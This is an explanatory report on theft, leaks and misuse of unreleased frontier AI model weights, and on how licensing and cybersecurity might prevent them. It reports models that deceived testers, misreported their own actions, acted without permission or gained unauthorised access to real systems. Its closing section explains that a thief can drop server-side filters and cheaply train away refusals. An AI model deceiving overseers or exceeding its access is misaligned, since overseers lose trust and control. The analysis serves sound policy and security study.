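# Theft and misuse of unreleased AI models, and whether cybersecurity alone can prevent it

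## What is an unreleased AI model, and how can outsiders get hold of it?

An unreleased AI model is a fully or partly trained model that its developer has not made available to the public. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, hold models back for various reasons. Training may still be running, tests may be unfinished or have gone badly, or the model may have an ability, such as finding security holes in software, that the company does not want everyone to have. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, each publicly held back a model it had already trained.

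An unreleased model is not on the market, but it still exists as files on the developer's machines. Outsiders can try to copy those files or use the model on those machines. What they would gain depends on what the files contain.

### Weights, checkpoints and file size

A large language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, uses "weights" to mean every parameter that a model learns in training.

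Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The training program then repeats one step an enormous number of times. It feeds the model a batch of text, measures how far the predictions were from the real text, works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

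After enough repetitions, the calculation gives useful answers, and the final values encode nearly everything the model can do. In a second phase, called post-training, developers refine the model for specific tasks and usually teach it to refuse harmful requests. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), recent gains in capability come increasingly from this phase.

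A large training run takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which fail along the way. The training program therefore saves the model's current weights at intervals, and after a crash the engineers restart from the latest saved copy, called a checkpoint. They also keep older checkpoints for comparison. Anyone with the right software can run any of these checkpoints, and a late one is nearly as capable as the finished model. A checkpoint from before post-training has not been trained to refuse requests, so a thief would have few safeguards to remove.

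The size of a weight file is simple arithmetic: the number of weights times the bytes that each one takes up. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, comes to

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 TB if each weight is rounded to one byte, which operators often do to save memory, with a small loss of quality. A checkpoint saved for resuming training can be several times larger because it also holds the training program's bookkeeping for every weight, but a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need that data. Frontier developers mostly keep their real weight counts secret, so the trillion is only illustrative. It is the right order of magnitude, though, since RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes, relying on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. An ordinary portable drive holds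 2 TB, but a transfer of that size is conspicuous on a company network, and RAND counts the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender.

A copy of the file is as good as the original because the file is only data, and the same numbers loaded into the same software produce the same calculation. The word "theft" is slightly misleading because copying leaves the original in place. The developer can therefore discover the loss only from traces of the copying, such as access logs and network traffic, or because the copy turns up somewhere.

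According to RAND, a thief who has the weights also needs computing power to run the model and its architecture, the blueprint for how the numbers fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Developers find the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weight file. Training a model costs far more than running one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are old now and prices have changed, but this difference in cost is the reason someone would steal the weights.

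### The ways of being unreleased

"Unreleased" covers several different situations, and they expose the weights to different numbers of people and machines.

A partly trained model exists only as checkpoints of its unfinished weights, which can stay in storage for some time if the developer pauses training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefly paused the training of its most capable systems in the autumn of 2026 and resumed it after cutting the models' internet access.

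After training a model, the developer tests it and adds safeguards against harmful use: further training, filters, monitoring and account controls. GPT-6 Astra was at this stage when OpenAI published *path to astra* in September 2026. The company had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and had set up monitoring. It planned to release the model "soon", but at first only a group of testers would be able to use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work.

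A developer can also use a finished model internally, to write code or produce training data for other models, and never offer it to customers. Outsiders may not know the model exists. But it isn't isolated, because the company has to keep it running on machines that its employees use every day in order to benefit from it.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known model that a developer offered only to a few partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. The group included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. By June about 150 organisations had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

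On 9 June Anthropic replaced the preview with Claude Mythos 5 and marked the older model as deprecated. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's register of its models, uses "deprecated" for models that still work but that the company no longer recommends, and "retired" for models that no longer answer requests. The preview was still listed as deprecated in November 2026, after Anthropic had added that month's new models to the register. Even if Anthropic retired the preview, the file would remain, because the company has committed to preserving model weights for the long term.

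Access to the successors has widened gradually. Organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 version, through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can also use it through Anthropic's code-scanning product.

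Anthropic sells a public model, Claude Fable 5, alongside Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. When a user asks Fable 5 a risky question on certain topics, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic is therefore withholding a way of using the model, and it does so with software that is separate from the weights. If the underlying model is literally one file, as Anthropic's wording suggests, a thief who copied the weights of the publicly available Fable 5 would also have most or all of what the company withholds in Mythos 5. Releasing a model to the public on the developer's servers is very different from an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the file for anyone to download.

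OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October 2026, but scrapped the release in late September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These problems concern how the model behaves toward an honest user, so they might not bother a thief much.

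OpenAI never resumed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, Bloomberg reported. But according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, OpenAI may use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training, which would require keeping the shelved model's weights.

### Four things that people call theft

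News reports use "stolen", "leaked", "breached" and "copied" loosely to describe four different events. These events differ in what the outsider still has after the developer finds out.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of the developer's systems. An intruder gets into a machine that stores the weights, or takes over an account that can read them, and sends the file elsewhere. The developer cannot switch off the stolen copy or see what anyone asks it, although new passwords may prevent further theft.

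Model weights can also leak without a break-in, when someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or an outside researcher, passes them on or posts them online. A leak is as permanent as a theft, and once the weights are posted publicly, any number of people can have copies. In 2024, RAND reported at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

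Only someone with access to a model's weights can leak it. The Glasswing partners could send questions to Mythos Preview and read the answers, but they never received its weights, so they could not leak them. Anthropic distinguishes the platforms it runs itself from those its cloud partners operate, and on a cloud partner's platform, some of that company's staff may work close to the weights.

In unauthorised use, an outsider obtains a login or gets in through a contractor, then queries the model while its weights stay on servers the developer controls. Something like this seems to have happened to Mythos Preview within weeks of its launch. Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access. Anthropic then confirmed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, that it was investigating a report of access through an outside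 vendor's systems. At that point it had found no sign that the problem reached its own systems. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone stole the model itself, although headlines called the incident a breach of Mythos.

The developer can end this kind of access quickly, though it could not cut off someone who had a copy of the weights. At 5:21 in the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access to the older preview, while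 the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. By 1 July the government had lifted the order and Anthropic was restoring access, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

But cutting off a user does not take back what the user has already received. If the model has written a working attack on some software, the user can still use it after losing access.

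In distillation, an outsider sends a model many questions, records the replies and trains a second model on them until it responds in much the same way. Anthropic calls this "illicit distillation" when someone does it to Claude without permission, according to Help Net Security. The outsider never obtains the original model's weights, but does need the means to train the second model. Once the developer spots the pattern, it can block the accounts and stop further collection, but nobody can recall a model the outsider has already trained. That model is usually weaker than the original and picks up mainly the abilities that the questions drew out.

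An unreleased model is harder to distil than a released one, because a distiller has to be able to query a model to imitate it. If only the developer's staff can use the model, an outsider must first get in by one of the other routes. A model that 150 partner organisations can use is more exposed, because each extension of access adds accounts that an outsider could misuse, even if it adds no copies of the weights.

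### Who might want one

Criminals could sell a stolen model, demand a ransom for it, or use it for their own break-ins. A competitor would save the time and money needed for training. States have the most patience and resources. RAND, which grades attackers by their resources, points out that discussions of company security often ignore states' high-priority operations. Any of these attackers may also work through a supplier, or through an insider they bribe, threaten or plant in the company. (A model that copies itself out on its own initiative is a separate problem.) What attackers need to take depends on their aims. A gang that wants to rob a bank this month may need only a borrowed login, whereas a government that wants to use the model for years, out of the developer's sight, has reason to steal the weights.

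## Why is a withheld AI model not like a shelved drug?

Since 2023, American senators, AI executives and researchers have proposed that the government license the most capable AI models, often citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example. A developer would test its model, submit the results and release the model only if a regulator agreed. When the FDA refuses a drug, the company usually shelves it and few people ever come into contact with it. A refused AI model would still be a file that someone could copy, so a refusal would achieve less.

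### How drug approval contains a bad drug

The FDA's power over new drugs is an example of approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before the next stage, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The regulator's power to refuse matters as much as the tests. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required AI developers to report some test results but did not let officials stop a release.

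Before a company in the United States can study a compound in people, it must test the compound in animals and register it with the FDA as an investigational new drug. Phase I trials then test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in people who have it. The company submits a large dossier of results to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the FDA can still require further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

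Congress introduced this veto after a disaster described in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections. It had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company shipped 633 crates. More than 100 people died before the FDA recovered the remaining 234 gallons, which took nearly all of its inspectors and chemists. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

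The inspectors could end the poisoning because the poison was in bottles. They could trace the shipments and collect the bottles, and nobody would then drink from them.

A regulator that rejects a drug before it goes on sale doesn't have to pull it from the market later. To harm many people with a rejected compound, someone would have to manufacture it in quantity, ship it and get patients to take it, and plenty of people could notice along the way. Carpenter and Ezell describe health insurers as a second regulator in practice, since they pay only for recognised providers and listed products. Drug enforcement agencies also pursue unauthorised production. Some people get round the system, for instance by taking dietary supplements as medicine, but building a mass market for a rejected drug in secret is hard.

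Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this kind of regulation workable and ask how far frontier AI meets them:

| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule with a registered legal status | Fine-tuning, or new software around a model, can change its risks, so it is unclear when a new product begins |
| Identifiable firms | Development is expensive and patents need an owner, so the firms are well known | The leading developers are known, but cheaper methods could add many more |
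| Measurable risk | Doctors know the likely harms, such as liver damage, and trials give their probabilities | No established indicators of catastrophic risk exist, and a model may behave better in tests than in use |
| Visible testing | Companies register trials and run them with hospitals and outside statisticians | Developers share little about their internal tests |
| Visible development | A company can hardly develop and sell a medicine in secret | The largest training runs use conspicuous amounts of computing power, but smaller or foreign ones may escape notice |

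Having a manageable number of firms helps with all of these, as do the professional standards of doctors and scientists. Even so, drug companies do not always finish the tests they owe. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research.

The list covers what a regulator can see and measure. It does not include theft, presumably because a thief would have as much trouble as anyone else making and distributing a rejected compound.

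### Why a refused model is different

Many experimental drugs never reach the market, and Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that someone will seize one and put it to another use. With algorithms, they see little to stop unsafe use by others except strong intellectual property and cybersecurity protections. Outsiders might steal the weights or develop a similar model. They add that intellectual property law is of limited help because it mostly deals with people who copy for profit rather than people who want to do harm.

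Carpenter had made the point in January of the same year in a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024). He worried there that others would develop such products and put them to "misaligned purposes", but did not mention stolen weights. Both versions cite *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024), which circulated as a draft in 2023 and appeared in the *George Washington Law Review* in December 2024. Its section on licensing does not compare models with shelved drugs, and the wording of the contrast is Carpenter's.

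The remark takes up only a few lines in either paper. Written out in steps, the argument behind it runs like this:

1. The model is complete before the regulator rules. A regulator can judge what a model is able to do only by testing it, so the developer has to train it first. By then the weights are on the developer's machines, and a refusal does not remove them. A drug under review also exists, but mostly in the amounts that its trials require.

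2. Copying the model costs almost nothing. Someone who stole a crate of an experimental drug would have one crate. Someone who copies the weights once can make any number of further copies.

3. The thief needs no factory. Running a model takes suitable computers, which a thief may own or be able to rent, whereas a drug takes raw materials, chemists and a production line. No doctor prescribes a stolen model's answers and no insurer pays for them, so most of the people who might notice a rejected drug in circulation have no counterpart.

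4. The thief can change what the model is for. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour or abilities, and so can the software around it. The regulator's test results may therefore be a poor guide to the stolen version. A thief could misuse a painkiller as a poison, but could not retrain it.

If these steps hold, a refusal keeps the model off the market, but only the developer's security keeps it away from outsiders. A deployment licence, which is permission to release a model, doesn't require any particular security while the developer is training and testing. It leaves the whole period before release uncovered unless some other rule applies. (Some laws now impose security duties without any licence.)

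Approving a model for release would not remove the danger of theft, because a thief can also try to steal the weights of a model that is on sale. But a withheld model is a more attractive target in one respect, because the thief gets abilities that nobody can buy and that defenders have had little chance to prepare for.

Careful testing would also delay release. Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 2.8 years for drug applications between 1986 and 1992, and of 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. A drug locked in a cabinet does not become more dangerous during a long review. If an AI regulator took ten months, the model's weights could be stolen at any point in that period, although they would become less valuable to a thief as competitors caught up.

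A regulator could order the developer to delete a refused model. That would prevent later theft and misuse if the developer found every copy and nobody had already taken one. But a refused model may still be worth a great deal to the company that trained it, as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra may be to OpenAI.

### Stolen research and discarded poisons

The contrast is too simple, because outsiders steal drug research too. Formulas and trial results are information, and a thief can copy them as easily as model weights. In July 2020 the British, American and Canadian governments accused hackers linked to Russian intelligence of targeting organisations developing Covid-19 vaccines. That December the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, disclosed a cyberattack on its systems, and Pfizer and BioNTech said the intruders had gained access to documents from their vaccine application.

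A thief who can run a stolen AI model has the working product, while a thief who steals the documents for a shelved vaccine still needs someone to produce the doses, keep them pure, transport them and persuade people to take them. The documents might still save a rival months of research.

The attack on the European regulator also points to a drawback of approval regulation that its supporters need to address. A regulator collects secrets from every firm it oversees, which makes it worth attacking. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, want AI regulators to ask only for information they clearly need and to show it to few people. *Certified Safe* also calls for information and personnel security at the regulator. If an AI regulator kept its own copy of the weights for testing, thieves could try to steal them from the regulator as well as from the developer.

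A harder objection is that a rejected chemical can itself be a weapon. In the 1950s a British company withdrew a new pesticide, Amiton, because it was too poisonous. That toxicity made it useful to military researchers, whose work on the same family of compounds led to the nerve agent VX.

Software has since made such compounds easier to find. In a 2022 experiment cited by Guha and colleagues, Fabio Urbina and colleagues had a drug-discovery model search for toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 that met their threshold for toxicity, including VX and many other known chemical weapons. According to Anderljung and colleagues, it also generated new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. A pharmaceutical company's records of why its drugs failed could be similarly useful to a poisoner.

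However, the experiment produced only a list of predictions. To use it, someone would have to obtain the ingredients, make one of the substances without being killed by it, and get it to the victims. Guha and colleagues conclude from cases like this that governments may prevent more harm by controlling laboratories and raw materials than by controlling language models.

A withheld model differs from a shelved drug more for some kinds of harm than for others. Someone who uses a stolen model to design a chemical or biological weapon still needs a laboratory to make it, much like someone who has stolen a drug formula. Hacking doesn't require one, because the model can write the attack code and the targets are already online. The comparison is therefore weakest for models with strong hacking abilities, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

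### Permission to train

If a deployment licence comes too late, the obvious remedy is to require permission earlier. Anderljung and 23 colleagues from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out this option in 2023. The deployment licence they describe resembles the rules for medicines, in that a developer may release a model widely once it has shown that the model meets a set of safety standards. A developer would need a development licence to train the model at all.

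They want the second licence as well because thieves can steal a model before its release, or insiders can leak it. Developers also use a model on a small scale long before they release it, when crowdworkers test it and staff work with it, so development and deployment overlap in practice. And a company may never intend to release a model. It could instead sell inventions it creates with the model, in which case a deployment licence might never apply. With the second licence, the regulator would also learn more about what companies are building and could adapt its rules faster.

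Guha and colleagues cite this paper and describe the motives for development licences in nearly the same terms. Those motives are fears that models will be stolen or leaked, that they will become available through small test deployments, and that developers will escape regulation with models they never mean to deploy widely. Guha and colleagues attribute the proposal to "OpenAI researchers", but only some of its authors were from OpenAI.

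A development licence could require a company to protect its models from theft and to assess the risks before a training run. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought such licences could be too burdensome for the systems of the day. They reserved licensing for AI that might cause large-scale harm and that lighter rules could not handle.

Carpenter and Ezell raise the same question and mention several activities that might need approval: a large training run, certain changes to a model after its main training, and the operation of a large datacentre that trains and stores regulated models. Of these, a datacentre licence is the most relevant to theft, because the regulator would inspect the building and the machines that hold the weights, regardless of what the models could do. Guha and colleagues report that Microsoft has proposed licences both for large models and for the datacentres that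 host them.

*Certified Safe* turns the idea into a procedure based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, a developer would apply for a "Training Authorization". The application would describe the model, give a timetable and estimate how the model's abilities would grow during training. The regulator would verify that the agreed safety and security measures were in place.

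The regulator would then monitor the training. Meanwhile, it would list the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document with the conditions for its legal use and the security measures that must continue afterwards.

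Under this procedure, someone would inspect the developer's security before there was a model to steal. The regulator could also refuse permission to train, which is the only refusal that leaves no weights to steal. *Certified Safe* gives theft as a reason to regulate from early development until after release, and lists the large rewards for stealing a model among the industry features that make AI more dangerous.

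It also acknowledges several difficulties. Developers might use a model without permission, for example inside the company, where outsiders would see little of it. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. Computing power is a crude way to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. And the process could slow American developers down.

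The regulator would also have to decide how well to protect a model before anyone knew what it could do, and Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly. Demanding the strongest protection for every large training run would impose heavy costs on developers whose models turned out to be harmless. But if the regulator required less at first and raised the requirement only after alarming test results, a thief might already have a copy. *Certified Safe* recommends that developers consider estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints during training. This would give earlier warning, but the checkpoint that revealed the danger would already be worth stealing.

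### The case against licensing

Guha and colleagues doubt that licensing would work, and some of their doubts apply to any AI licence. They first question the danger itself. In an appendix, they compare what ChatGPT and Wikipedia reveal about biological weapons and find the pointers similar, so they ask whether rules for language models would make anyone safer. The comparison used an early chatbot, so it is weak evidence about the models that developers hold back in 2026, and it has no bearing on hacking.

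Their doubts about evasion are stronger. The software for training models is freely available, researchers have published many of the designs, and small models can match larger ones at a fraction of the cost. Companies have altered products to avoid export controls, and the United States would struggle to stop unlicensed training abroad. A licence therefore seems unlikely to stop everyone who might build a dangerous model.

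Licensing looks better as a way to prevent theft. A thief who wants the most capable model has to steal it from one of a few companies, and the regulator knows which companies they are. Carpenter and Ezell add that the largest training runs use so much computing power that the firms supplying it could notice an unreported one. A small unlicensed developer may well escape the rules, but it is unlikely to have the model that a foreign intelligence service wants most.

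Carpenter and Ezell expect that developers might move laboratories and datacentres to places with rules that cost less to follow, and weights stored there might be less protected than before. The history of drug regulation offers some reassurance. European regulators were long more lenient than the FDA, but they gradually moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider them stricter.

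Guha and colleagues also argue that regulators cannot write good standards without knowing what a product is for. A crash test works because it imitates real accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate, and frequent updates can change the model after approval. The FDA had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, but those are far narrower in scope than frontier models. This is probably the most serious objection when the question is whether a model is safe to release, and Carpenter and Ezell largely share it. They name the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI.

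This objection mostly doesn't apply to security standards. An inspector can check who is able to read the weights, how the company screens its staff and whether its machines log every copy, all without knowing what the model will be used for. The regulator needs to judge how the model might be used only when deciding which developers must meet the standard and how strict it should be.

It is easy to get wrong which AI companies should need a licence. A bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licences only from "dominant" platforms, which it defined by their monthly users and sales. Guha and colleagues observe that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. The problem is worse for unreleased models, because a company with few customers and one extremely capable model in testing would need no licence, even though it would be an attractive target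 for thieves.

Guha and colleagues also doubt that the government could hire and keep enough technical experts to define the criteria, review applications and catch violations. Carpenter and Ezell point to banking, a closely supervised industry, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, so AI could require far fewer inspectors. But they would need rare skills, since they would have to judge whether a company's defences could withstand an attack by a foreign state.

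Guha and colleagues' last main objection is that licensing would favour the companies that already lead. They point to the drug industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion. Large AI companies could bear such costs, but small ones might not. The leaders could also lobby for rules that suit them, and outsiders would have fewer chances to find flaws in the technology. A strict security requirement adds to the problem because strong protection is expensive. However, it would be hard to exempt small developers if their models were as dangerous as large developers' models.

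Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on broader grounds in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat licences to build or distribute powerful AI as nonproliferation, an attempt to limit how many people can obtain a capability. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. They also warn that concentrating the technology in a few hands creates single points of failure, and they would put more effort into making society resilient to misuse.

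Theft strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If safety depends on only three companies having a certain ability, one successful break-in at any of them can end the arrangement. The three should still have to protect their weights well, because resilience takes time to build and better security can delay the need for it. But the argument is a reason not to rely on the licence alone, since a licensed company can meet every requirement and still lose its weights to an attacker the requirements weren't designed to stop.

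Carpenter and Ezell are more open to approval regulation than these critics, but they suspect that the conditions for it do not yet exist. They would let regulators learn from lighter rules first, as happened with drugs. A 1906 law let the US government remove bad medicines only after they were on sale. Congress added a veto in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell see a flaw in this gradual approach because the worst harms from AI may be hard to recover from. The theft of a dangerous model could be one of them. After the deaths of 1937, Congress passed a better law and inspectors collected the remaining bottles. Congress could also pass a better law after a theft of weights, but inspectors could not be sure they had found every copy.

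## What could a thief do with a stolen model?

A stolen weight file does nothing until someone runs it. To run it, the thief needs suitable hardware, serving software (the program that loads the weights and passes questions to the model) and people who can operate both. For some purposes, the thief must also remove safeguards that are still in the weights. These requirements affect who could benefit from a theft and how much.

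### Hardware, software and staff

Large models run on accelerators, chips designed to do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. The weights have to fit in the accelerators' own fast memory, because a model that fetched them from a disk for every word would be uselessly slow. An accelerator with 192 GB of memory is ordinary data-centre equipment, and manufacturers sell servers that hold eight:

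8 × 192 GB = 1,536 GB

A model with a trillion weights, rounded to one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. It fits in one server and leaves 536 GB for keeping track of the conversations in progress. If a long conversation takes up 10 GB, one server can handle about 50 at once, though the real figure depends on the model's design. At two bytes per weight, the model would need two servers.

Rental prices vary, but at $4 per accelerator per hour, one server would cost

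8 × $4 × 24 hours × 30 days = $23,040 a month.

A thief who wanted to run a thousand copies at once would need 8,000 accelerators. These would cost about $23 million a month and use about 10 megawatts of electricity, so the thief would need a data centre.

One server is enough for many criminal purposes. A gang could run 50 break-ins at once, day and night, for less than it might collect from a single ransom. The company renting out the server might not notice, since many customers legitimately run open-weight models of a similar size. A state that wanted to read a whole population's messages, or to do the work of thousands of researchers, would need a data centre. Several states have one, although export controls on advanced chips make such work harder for some of them.

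Software is a smaller obstacle. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) points out that the code for running a published model usually comes with the weights or is straightforward to write. A stolen proprietary model is harder to run, because the thief may not have the developer's serving software and free programs may not support an unusual design. Experienced engineers could probably adapt a free program, but mistakes might leave the model slow or subtly worse than the original.

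The thief would need only a few such engineers. A state can assign them to the job, but a gang may have to recruit someone who will wonder where the file came from. A gang that can't run the model could still try to sell it to someone who can.

According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of running servers, a competitor could reuse, fine-tune or sell access to a stolen model at "negligible marginal cost". That cost is negligible compared with the cost of training, but a thief would still have to pay for hardware, and would pay much more to run a large number of copies as hackers than to run a few dozen.

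### Which safeguards survive a theft

Some safeguards are part of the weights, and others are separate software on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 confirms that the two models have the same weights and explains how the software around Fable 5 blocks hacking requests. A program called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation. If it detects something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then takes over.

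These filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts in one test of writing attack code. A thief would simply run the weights without them.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Software on the developer's servers | Gone |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer's view of its customers' conversations | Gone |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer's customer accounts | Gone, because the thief needs no account |
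| Fixes and recall | The developer changes the model or switches it off | No effect on the stolen copy |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Still there, but the thief can train them away |
| Gaps in knowledge, if the developer filtered the training data | The weights | Still there, and harder to undo |

The biggest loss from a theft may be the developer's ability to monitor how the model is used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, involving suspected state groups, criminals and spyware vendors, among others. Anthropic could ban the accounts, improve its filters and warn the authorities because the conversations had taken place on systems it could monitor. It does not catch everyone quickly. Members of a criminal network stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about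 three weeks to attack others. If they had stolen the model's weights instead, they could have kept using the model indefinitely.

The refusals a model learns in training are stored in its weights, so a thief would get them too. However, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the research and describes safety training as shallow and cheap to reverse for anyone with the weights. In one experiment it cites, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. That model is old and small by current standards, but even if the job cost a hundred times as much on a frontier model, the total would be under $20,000.

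Developers can even weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on common, harmless data, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). There is little dispute that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting access to open-weight models but accepts that fine-tuning can remove a model's guardrails with very little computing power.

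Fine-tuning has limits. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025, it reported that versions fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions this result among newer attempts to make open models resistant to misuse, so OpenAI's precautions may explain part of it. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that removing a refusal is much easier than adding an ability the model never had. This limit offers little protection if a frontier model is stolen, because the thief chose it for the abilities it already has.

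A thief could misuse some stolen models without retraining them. When Anthropic tested the finished Mythos 5 on hacking tasks with the filters off, the model performed them. For much of its work on biological risk, the company used a "helpful-only" version, which it makes for testing by leaving out the training against harmful requests. Such a version would be more useful to a thief than the finished model. Anthropic did not compare the two directly but expects them to have broadly similar dangerous abilities, although the helpful-only version still tended to hold back on a small fraction of risky biology tasks.

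### What the thief could use it for

Carpenter's phrase "misaligned purposes" could cover almost any use, but four come up repeatedly in developers' own reports: cyberattacks, surveillance, help with weapons, and AI research by a rival. A stolen model would help more with some of these than with others.

Of the ways to misuse a stolen model, cyberattacks require the least beyond the model itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives known crashes in Firefox 147 and has to turn one into an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox that normally confines an attacker who gets this far, so these figures overstate the danger to someone using the real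 browser.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks. The model completed an attack on a small company's network in six of ten attempts. No model the institute had tested could complete an attack on a similar network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, though the best reached step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 also failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had managed in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, poorly secured business networks once it was inside them.

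The June 2026 tests did not find a model that could break into a well-defended bank by itself. But a thief could help a stolen model, and later models may do better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Skilled attackers have already used weaker models in large hacking campaigns. Anthropic says a group it links to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognised the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote them until they were no longer detected. In another operation, criminals stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.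 None of the hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos models. Someone with stolen Mythos weights could run the same kind of campaign with a stronger model.

Surveillance depends more on volume. The Russian group used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, copied conversations from WhatsApp accounts and got into live camera feeds. Other customers built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. If one server handles 50 conversations at once, a thousand servers could run 50,000, each processing intercepted messages. Picking out names and opinions in messages doesn't require the best model. A state with that many servers could do most of this with a model it downloaded legally, so a stolen model would probably help less with surveillance than with hacking.

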